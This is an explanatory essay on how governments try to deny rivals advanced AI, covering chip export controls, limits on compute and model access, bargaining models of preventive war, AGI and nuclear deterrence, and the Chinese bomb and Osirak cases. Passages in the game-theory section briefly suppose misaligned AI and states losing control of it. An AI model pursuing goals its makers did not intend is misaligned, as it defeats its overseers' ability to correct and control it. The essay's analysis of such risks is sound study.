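# How governments try to keep rival states from acquiring advanced AI

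## What is preventive action, and which AI capabilities do governments try to withhold?

In international relations, preventive action is a measure that a state takes, without facing an imminent attack, to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Examples include bombing a weapons factory before it opens and refusing to sell the rival the machines needed to equip it. In artificial intelligence, the main preventive measure so far is the export control, a rule that forbids companies to send certain goods or knowledge abroad without a government licence. Since 2018, the United States has tightened its controls to keep the most advanced computer chips, and the means of making them, out of China. These chips do the calculations behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

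Pre-emptive action, by contrast, is a measure against an attack that a state believes to be imminent. In June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in the Sinai, Israeli aircraft destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground. Textbooks usually class that strike as pre-emptive, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that had not yet started up. That raid was preventive because Iraq had no bomb and Israel struck to keep it from getting one. The Royal Australian Air Force's glossary makes the same distinction, tying pre-emptive strikes to "clearly imminent danger" and preventive ones to a capability that the adversary does not yet have.

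In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the US research organisation RAND, Karl Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually is not. He reserves the term "preventive attack" for armed force and related means such as cyberattacks, and excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition. By that definition, an export control is a preventive action but not a preventive attack.

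The US chip controls aim to slow China's development of competitive capabilities, including in defence and intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The controls are not pre-emptive, because they respond to a worry about the coming years and do not depend on any belief that China is about to attack. People still call them pre-emptive because the word means little more than "early" in everyday English. Specialists can also use the word loosely. Mueller's heading "protect and preempt" covers attacks on weapons that a rival has yet to develop, which he describes as preventive in the text underneath.

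Much of the concern is about future systems such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Definitions vary slightly. Mueller's also requires that the system can improve itself, because this ability leads enthusiasts to expect explosive economic growth and transformed armed forces soon after AGI arrives. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether that prospect could tempt states into war, either to secure the advantages or to deny them to rivals. Other fears concern existing models. Officials in Beijing worry that frontier models such as Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, could help cyberattackers, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

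### What a state needs for frontier AI

Denial means withholding the inputs another state needs to build a capability. Frontier AI requires at least six such inputs, and some are much easier to withhold than others.

Most policy discussions put chips first. Chips supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The important ones are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel, and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data. The US companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading GPUs. A government can withhold chips by requiring a licence to sell any chip above a set performance level and then refusing the licence.

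A country that cannot buy chips may try to make them, which requires chipmaking machines. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, are the hardest to replace. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light, while an older kind that can still make good chips uses deep ultraviolet light. Chipmakers also need equipment for etching and for depositing thin layers of material, and engineers need specialised software to design the circuits. Governments can block both the sale and the upkeep of machines. The Dutch government, for example, requires the lithography company ASML to get a licence before it services some machines already in China or supplies them with spare parts and software updates.

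Developers do not have to own chips, because they can rent compute over the internet from a data centre in another country. In September 2026 the Chinese company Tencent reportedly signed a five-year lease with the US company Oracle for data centres in Southeast Asia, to train models on Nvidia chips that US controls keep out of China. Oracle reportedly cancelled the deal in November under pressure from the Trump administration, according to the Congressional Research Service. To withhold rented compute, a government has to regulate the companies that operate the data centres. A US rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. The rule also requires a licence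 for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's permission and without repeating the training. Governments can require a licence to export weights, and developers can guard them against theft. The US first attempted such licensing in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, the rule would have barred exports of the most advanced models' weights to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Elsewhere, it would have let only companies from a small group of close partners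 store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Trump administration never applied the rule, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, formally revoked it.

A rival that can access another firm's model can benefit from it even without the weights. It can use the model directly, and it can collect the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the same abilities. Prominent US AI companies and senior US officials have accused Chinese organisations of distilling US models on a large scale without permission. A developer can close accounts or refuse customers from a given country, and a government can order it to. The US government issued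 such an order in June 2026, soon after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic replied that the order would force it to switch the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction a few weeks later, citing the company's work with the government on security risks.

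Governments also try to withhold the expertise of skilled people. Engineers who have tuned a chipmaking machine or trained a large model hold much of the knowledge needed to do it again. Governments can refuse them visas, forbid them to work for a rival, or require a company to get a licence before sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign employee. US law calls such sharing a "deemed export". These controls have more gaps than most. The Congressional Research Service lists training Chinese staff to calibrate chipmaking machines and operate design software among the activities that US controls still allow.

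Physical goods are generally the easiest of these inputs to withhold, because few companies make them and they have to cross a border. Smugglers do move chips, but model weights are harder to withhold because a thief can copy them and send them electronically, leaving the original in place.

### Measures from mild to severe

Limits on investment are among the milder measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order, implemented by a 2024 rule, prohibits some US investments in Chinese chips and AI and requires investors to notify the government of others. The concern is that investors bring contacts and expertise as well as money. China restricts deals too. In April 2026, it ordered the US company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based maker of AI agents whose parent company was founded in China.

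Export controls interfere more, since they stop sales that both buyer and seller want. They can still be fairly flexible, because officials may refuse nearly every application or judge each one separately, and can attach conditions. Limits on model access work similarly but apply to a service instead of a product, although the Anthropic episode shows how quickly a broad order can disable a government's own industry.

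Sanctions target a person or organisation rather than a product. A government that imposes full financial sanctions freezes the target's assets and forbids its own citizens and banks to deal with the target at all. BIS's Entity List is narrower. It names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence, but a listed company can still hold a dollar bank account.

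Covert sabotage and military attack are among the most severe forms of preventive action. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists many possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations and transmission lines, the models themselves, and people from researchers to investors. The means he considers range from subtle software manipulation to assassination and long-range missiles. He notes that states have used or contemplated nearly all of these means against nuclear weapons programmes. Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to promote stability, an approach called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

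This order ranks measures by how much force they involve, but a less forceful measure can have a greater effect. For example, a well-enforced ban on lithography machines could set a rival back further than a cyberattack on one data centre. Mueller adds that the victim's response will depend on how outrageous the act is and how clearly the victim can trace it. Governments publish their export controls, so the target knows whom to blame and can retaliate or bargain. A saboteur may hope never to be found out, which makes sabotage harder to deter with threats of retaliation.

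### Dual-use technology and military-civil fusion

Most of the inputs to AI are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military purposes. The same kind of GPU can run software that reads X-rays for a hospital, ranks pages for a search engine, or picks out vehicles in drone footage for an army. A government that bans the sale of these chips therefore hurts civilians as well as soldiers, and its own exporters lose revenue. A government that permits the sale has to trust the buyer, because inspecting a chip doesn't reveal how it will be used.

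A government can also try to sort buyers by who they are and what they intend. BIS once waived licence requirements for dual-use exports to Chinese military companies when the goods were for non-military uses, but restored the requirements in 2020 because it feared the technology would end up in military hands. Sorting only works if somebody can later check how the goods are used, and BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed buyers in China. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, argue that this problem is worse for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear programmes need visible facilities that have few other uses. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so verifying that a country uses AI only for peaceful ends would mean prying into both its military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards that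 would make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks.

American officials regard the difficulty as especially serious in China because of a policy called military-civil fusion, under which the Chinese government seeks to apply commercial advances in chips, AI and other technologies to military uses. The US armed forces also buy commercial AI, so the objection must involve more than military use of civilian technology. The Congressional Research Service, which writes for American legislators, mainly objects that Chinese industrial policy obscures which organisations and functions are military, and that it requires foreign firms in strategic sectors to take partners with government ties and to locate research in China, where the technology may spread. China's government describes its goal as technological self-reliance, and its 2014 plan for the chip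 industry aimed for a world-leading position in every part of the supply chain by 2030.

Concern about military-civil fusion has not produced a consistent American policy. Licence records that a congressional committee chairman published in November 2026 showed that BIS had approved sales of AI chips to Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent. These are large commercial companies, best known for online shopping, search, electric cars and messaging respectively, but the US government has determined that all four have ties to the Chinese military. Anyone who wants to allow commercial sales while keeping chips from the military has to explain how to do both when the same company is involved in each.

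### Who does the withholding

The United States leads these efforts, partly because its companies design the best AI chips and much of the software for designing them, and partly because it claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology. But it does not control the whole supply chain, and several of the most important companies are based in allied or partner countries.

The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced lithography. The Dutch government bars it from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to customers in China and requires licences for the better deep ultraviolet ones, but older models remain on sale. Japan, home to Tokyo Electron, another major equipment maker, began requiring licences for 23 types of technology in 2023. Neither government publicly labels China a country of concern. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips and run factories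 in China that depend on imported equipment, so American rules about that equipment directly affect Korean business. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips and has also made advanced chips designed by Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

These partners share some American concerns but also risk losing customers in China. The tension became public in November 2026 over the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress. It would give Washington 150 days to judge whether allies' controls on chipmaking equipment match its own, and would then extend US controls to the equipment of any ally that fell short. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in exaggerating disputes between allies, but Stanciuc (2026) reports the same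 objection from the Dutch government in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

China, the main target of these measures, is also moving to withhold its own AI technology. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, such as software that writes and modifies malicious code by itself. AsiaOne reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but still lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps.

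## When does a state have reason to act before a rival grows stronger?

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should be able to agree on a similar division without fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is the commitment problem: a state cannot bind itself not to use the power it will have later. No court can reliably hold a major power to its promises the way it can hold a company to a contract, so a state that expects to weaken has to consider what its rival will want once the rival is stronger. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that several apparently different causes of war share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

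### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A is stronger today, but its advantage is shrinking. If A attacks today, it wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize in both periods. If they fight tomorrow, A wins with probability p − D, where D is the shift in power. War reduces each side's payoff by c in either period. If they are still at peace tomorrow, B proposes a division, and A can accept it or fight.

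Attacking today is worth 2p − c to A. If A waits, the most B can give it today is the entire prize, worth 1. Tomorrow B will offer no more than A could get by fighting, p − D − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p − D − c. Since c is subtracted from both values, it cancels out, and A attacks when p + D is greater than 1.

Suppose p is 0.7 and c is 0.1. If D is 0.4, attacking is worth 1.3 to A. Waiting is worth at most 1.2, the whole prize today plus 0.2 tomorrow, so A attacks even if B concedes all of today's prize. If D is only 0.2, waiting is worth up to 1.4, and B can prevent the attack by conceding 0.9 of today's prize.

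When D is 0.4, both sides would prefer a deal in which A gets the whole prize today and 0.35 tomorrow. A would receive 1.35 instead of the 1.3 it can expect from war, and B would receive 0.65 instead of 0.5. But tomorrow A will be able to get only 0.2 by fighting, so B will have no reason to give it more than that. Because A can foresee this, it can't rely on B's promise, even if B is sincere when making it.

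The result depends on B making tomorrow's offer. If A made it, A could keep the savings from avoiding war and would attack only when p + D exceeded 1 + 2c. That threshold is 1.2 with these numbers, so a shift of 0.4 would no longer lead to war. A declining state therefore has less reason to attack now if it expects to keep some bargaining power, for instance because it controls something its rival needs.

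A has reason to attack because D is large, and any measure that cut D from 0.4 to 0.2 would remove that reason. The US chip controls are an attempt to reduce D, although the rival may regard the controls themselves as hostile.

### When the rival may be arming in secret

Both sides in the example know how large the shift in power will be, but real governments often have to guess whether a rival is building up its power at all. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its adversary could see every investment, the threat of preventive war would deter the dangerous ones without a war. The risk of war arises when a state can hope to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli.

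In their model, B decides whether to arm. If it does, A detects this with probability s. If it doesn't, there is nothing to detect, so A cannot tell an innocent B from one that has hidden its programme well. A then either attacks, which stops B from arming, or offers a division of the prize. Debs and Monteiro prove that preventive war can happen only if two conditions both hold:

G > W and (1 − s) × G > k

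A prefers a preventive war to living with the shift in power if G, B's gain from arming, is greater than W, the part of the prize that the war would destroy. G equals δ[w(1) − w(0)], where w(1) and w(0) are B's expected payoffs from war with and without the new weapons, and δ is the weight that B gives to the future. Arming is worthwhile for B, even though A might catch it, if (1 − s) × G is greater than k, where s is the chance that A catches B and k is the cost of arming.

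Suppose, for illustration, that G is 0.4, W is 0.2 and k is 0.1. If A would detect arming at least 75 per cent of the time, B does not arm and there is no war. If A would detect it only half the time, B arms in two cases out of three, and A attacks whenever it detects arming and half the time when it detects nothing. War then breaks out in two thirds of cases, and in a quarter of those wars B had not armed. Better detection makes wars rarer in the model and makes fewer of them mistaken. The United States and its allies made this kind of mistake in 2003, when they invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that it had already ended.

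Debs and Monteiro also analyse a longer game in which B can try again to arm after a war. A strike that delays B only briefly is then harder to justify. Paying B not to arm may fail too, because A would have another reason to fight: a successful war would end the payments.

Between the United States and China, W would include the danger of a nuclear exchange. If W is greater than G and arming is worthwhile for B, the model predicts that B arms and A accepts it. A government in A's position therefore has good reason to look for measures less harmful than war.

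### How sure must a government be?

A rough formula helps to compare mild measures with severe ones. A government has reason to act when

q × e × L > C

Here q is the chance that the state's assessment of the rival is right, L is the loss the state would suffer if the rival succeeded, e is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the loss the measure itself would cause the state, including through retaliation. The table uses invented numbers, with L set at 100.

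| Measure | Share of loss averted (e) | Cost (C) | Confidence needed (q) | Net gain if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military strike | 0.6 | 45 | above 0.75 | 9 |
| Export control | 0.2 | 4 | above 0.20 | 14 |

A government that thinks its assessment is as likely to be wrong as right has reason to impose the control but not to launch the strike. Even when a measure passes its threshold, another may do better. Here the control beats the strike even if the government is certain of its assessment, with a net gain of 16 against 15. The comparison is sensitive to the size of the loss, L. If L were 200, the strike would become the better choice once q passed about 0.51. If L were below 75, even certainty would not justify the strike.

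The formula treats the rival's plans as fixed, which is its most serious omission. A control might persuade the rival to start the crash programme that the government feared. If this added an expected loss of 10, the control's total expected loss would rise from 4 to 14 and the confidence needed from 0.20 to 0.70. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and urge the United States to avoid provoking such a race.

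The formula also leaves out timing. A government that waits may learn more about its rival, but may also lose the chance to act effectively. It also treats a measure's harm to the state that takes it as the same whether or not the assessment is right, but bombing a country that turns out to have had no programme would probably do more damage to the attacker's alliances and reputation. And the same officials often estimate both q and L, so fear of a terrible loss can lead them to overrate weak evidence.

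Mild measures may also help a state judge its rival's intentions, a benefit the formula leaves out. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state does not know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment makes faking cooperation less rewarding for the rising state. If the rising state cooperates anyway, the declining state has better evidence of good intentions and less reason to escalate to war. By this logic, export controls could make war less likely, but only if the rising state keeps cooperating under pressure.

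### Would states go to war over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash apply similar reasoning to AGI. RAND published the final version of their May 2025 working paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the final version's four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*: the nature of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable.

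The size of the shift largely determines L in the formula above, while effectiveness and cost correspond to e and C. A belief that conflict is inevitable also raises L, because a rival's strength is more dangerous if the rival intends to use it. That use could be an invasion, but Burdette and Demelash also include excessive demands by a rival that has become too strong to refuse.

A state that has fallen behind has less reason to attack if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because it can hope to catch up. Burdette and Demelash think the risk of attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Clark points out that advisers who convince leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful could make an attack more likely.

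After considering three scenarios for preventive action, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low. They find an attack more likely if a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent a rival from gaining one. Some possible reasons follow from the formula. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, so it can be more confident about how much it would lose if a rival caught up. It may also expect AGI to make its attack more effective and protect it from retaliation. A state that is behind would have to rely on a forecast and attack a stronger opponent.

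Many discussions of AGI focus on the danger of a desperate runner-up. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller recalls that strategic desperation led Japan to attack the United States in 1941. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AGI race would feel similarly desperate. But he also suggests that Beijing might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to put it to better use. Sabotage would then be counterproductive for China, because it would disrupt the research its spies hoped to collect.

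Burdette and Demelash kept their main conclusion between the working paper and the final version, but changed some of the wording. In the working paper's abstract, they discuss the risk of "preventive war". In the final abstract, they still ask whether the AI race could make war more likely, but they replace "preventive war" with "preventive military action" and "preventive attacks". The new wording is more careful, because a state could damage a data centre without starting a war. Even if war is unlikely, limited attacks may be more likely. The abstracts give no numerical probability for either.

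The final version also advises that, if AGI depends on enormous data centres, developers spread them out, harden them and build spares so that no single site is essential. An attack would then take more resources and achieve less.

### Would AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

Thirty years after "Rationalist Explanations for War", Fearon wrote a chapter on AGI for the same collection as Mueller. He argues that many people overstate what a country, at least one with nuclear weapons, would lose if a rival got AGI first.

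Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they allow a state to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet American superiority in warheads, tanks and soldiers has not made North Korea safe to invade or persuaded the Kim family to stop developing nuclear weapons. A country that grew immensely rich through AGI would face the same limit. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, in which size and strength decided the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent.

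AGI would change this only if it enabled a state to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or to stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. In a surprise attack, the state would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also use decoys to make the attack harder.

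Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely, partly because an opponent could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country instead of launching missiles. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems might work for a while, but the attacker would have to follow it with physical force before the rival recovered. Fearon expects the rival to disconnect its most important systems from outside networks (air-gapping). Some radio links would have to remain, and he suggests protecting them with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes.

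Fearon does see some dangers. AGI might help a state seize territory that its opponent doesn't consider vital. Efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could set off a risky arms race. He has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the most pressing problems then. He worries more about individuals and small groups using AGI to make biological or chemical weapons. If he is right, L is much smaller than the most alarmed writers suppose, and a strike on a rival's AI programme would be hard to justify at any level of confidence.

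*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the opposite, that whichever state first obtains an AGI that serves its interests dominates in every field and the loser cannot retaliate. In a nuclear standoff, the prospect of a more destructive war makes both sides more reluctant to strike first. But in the paper's AGI race, holding back does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the decision to deploy AGI does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. That conclusion holds only if AGI can overcome nuclear retaliation, which Fearon denies.

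Rendall and colleagues criticise Fearon for discounting superintelligence because it is hard to imagine. Nobody can list what such a system might invent, and they borrow a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The objection is fair but hard to base a policy on. As Fearon notes, if superintelligence could do anything that physics allows, a state's only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, including its own.

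### Beliefs and the cryptography announcement

Mueller's argument implies that states might still attack even if Fearon is right. He argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what decision-makers expect it to do. A government that wrongly believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to act as one that is correct. Fearon estimates the true loss, and Mueller explains why leaders may act on a different estimate. Fearon thinks mutual fear during an intense crisis is a more likely danger than a planned first strike.

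Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect both restraint and panic. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power because it was training a model. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a rival might take a similar risk if faced with an evident "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better successors.

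A recent discovery offers a partial test of both arguments. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. The news outlet The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

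Most of Fearon's argument still holds despite this. Breaking a cipher does not by itself reveal where a submarine is, and an air gap doesn't rely on cryptography. Printed codes can also be safe from mathematical advances, because nobody can break a code by calculation if it uses a random key that is as long as the message, stays secret and is used only once. The replacement standards are the kind of countermeasure that Fearon expects states to adopt. But his confidence in high-level encryption looks less justified, because AI has now found previously unknown flaws in algorithms in use. Outsiders don't know which algorithms these are, so they cannot tell whether any country's nuclear command system depends on them.

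The episode supports Mueller more strongly. Chinese officials know that two American companies have found a way to weaken some widely used cryptography and that Washington heard about it first. Unless they have other sources, they don't know which systems are at risk, so cautious planners may well assume the worst. Bitcoin's price fell sharply even though the companies had not named the cryptography it uses. The discovery also makes it harder for leaders to dismiss powerful AI as science fiction, a tendency that Rendall and colleagues gave as one reason to expect restraint. But a worried government can respond by replacing its ciphers, which costs far less than attacking a data centre. The announcement is too recent to show how Beijing will react.

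Sarah Kreps argues in another chapter of the collection that the greatest danger is a long period of this kind of uncertainty before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She suggests that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Debs and Monteiro's model supports her on openness, since wars become rarer in it as detection improves. The model offers less support for speed, because faster shifts in power give states more reason to attack. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees with Kreps on speed, arguing that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

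### When both sides can sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of games to model how the United States and China decide to treat each other. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. In Root's version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium (an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice) is mutual sabotage.

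The payoffs below are invented, but they have the order that defines any prisoner's dilemma. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. The United States does better by sabotaging in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2 each. They would each get 3 if both cooperated. Under MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, the threat of sabotage would instead deter states from bidding for AI dominance.

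Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough. Each makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate. With the payoffs in the table, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if each side gives the next round at least half as much weight as the present one. But the threat works only if the victim can retaliate in a next round, and a breakthrough that gave one side a decisive lead could remove that chance.

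A shared danger can have the opposite effect. Root finds that cooperation to prevent proliferation becomes possible when the analysis includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). Suppose that sabotage by either side makes AI projects more hurried and secretive, which lowers each country's expected payoff by 2. If China cooperates, the United States now gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by sabotaging. If China sabotages, the United States still does better by sabotaging, with 0 instead of −1. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual sabotage, and each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

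Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. They assume, as arguments for racing often do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that under these assumptions a race would increase the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, so states that value survival should prefer to cooperate.

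Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study a related game in which two countries cannot harm each other's projects and choose only whether to speed up their own by paying less attention to risk. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying, both are likely to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country develops AGI and that both have the same information, which rules out the secret arming that leads to war in Debs and Monteiro's model.

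In Root's opening game, states choose between cooperation and sabotage, but real governments can also use milder measures such as export controls. A government that wants to cooperate also needs a way to check that its rival is cooperating too. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that current methods of assessing its capabilities are imprecise. A country could therefore struggle to prove that it was honouring an agreement to slow down, or might hope to break one without being caught.

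## What do earlier attempts to stop rivals' weapons and technology show?

The formula in the previous section treats the chance that an assessment is right as a single number. Officials making decisions about real weapons programmes were often right about what a rival wanted but wrong about its methods or progress.

### China's first atomic bomb, 1963–64

In January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president would find a nuclear-armed China "intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show how seriously the US government looked for ways to stop China's nuclear programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the US armed services, listed options from diplomatic pressure to a blockade, sabotage, air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman,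 Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic but thought it would work better with Soviet cooperation. In July Kennedy sent an envoy to ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and predicted that a bomb would make China "more restrained".

American analysts knew that China was trying to build a nuclear bomb, but they wrongly assumed that it would use plutonium, as earlier nuclear powers had for their first tests. When spy planes photographed a uranium-processing plant at Baotou, analysts identified it as a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one. They also believed that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was too small to make weapons-grade material, though it was within months of producing enough for a bomb.

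In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids on China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down the aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men to a place as distant as Baotou. Baotou may also have been the wrong target, because a successful raid there would have left the plant at Lanzhou able to enrich uranium.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most careful analysis of the problem. He expected China to use a small arsenal mainly to deter attacks on its own territory, and argued that such an arsenal would not change the balance of military power in Asia. In April 1964 he estimated that a strike would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. It might miss sites unknown to the United States, and China would probably rebuild underground. He thought a strike would have one substantial benefit in removing India's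 immediate reason for building its own bomb.

Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided on 15 September 1964 to let the test go ahead unless war broke out for other reasons. An election was weeks away, and Moscow again refused to help. By then satellites had photographed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China. The CIA had concluded in August that the site could be ready within two months, but that China lacked the plutonium to test before the end of the year. On 15 October the agency's scientists changed their forecast to within the next six to eight months. China exploded its bomb the next day, and the debris showed that it contained uranium.

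Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good, since China did not use its bomb to menace its neighbours, as Kennedy had feared it would. That seems right, though one consequence of the restraint was India's test of a nuclear device in 1974. Washington instead worked with allies to keep advanced technology from the Chinese programme, but China still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

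### Osirak, 1981

Israel's government had good evidence that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase of a French reactor "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". It was much less clear whether the reactor could produce enough plutonium for one. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of how much it could have made. Even the most sophisticated bomb designs need about 5 kilograms, and Iraq may have needed more.

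| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. French technicians were always at the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sent inspectors. Reiter notes that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. If France had noticed, it could have stopped supplying fuel. Critics of the inspections pointed out that Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors away for months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, but some French technicians stayed and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

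On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The raid's effect on Iraq's pursuit of a bomb is still disputed.

Many Israeli analysts regard the raid as a success. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that later events prolonged the delay well beyond what the loss of a reactor would normally cause. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case for the raid Reiter considers the best, stresses that Iraq had to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which proved extremely difficult. Iraq still had no bomb when the United States and its allies attacked it in 1991.

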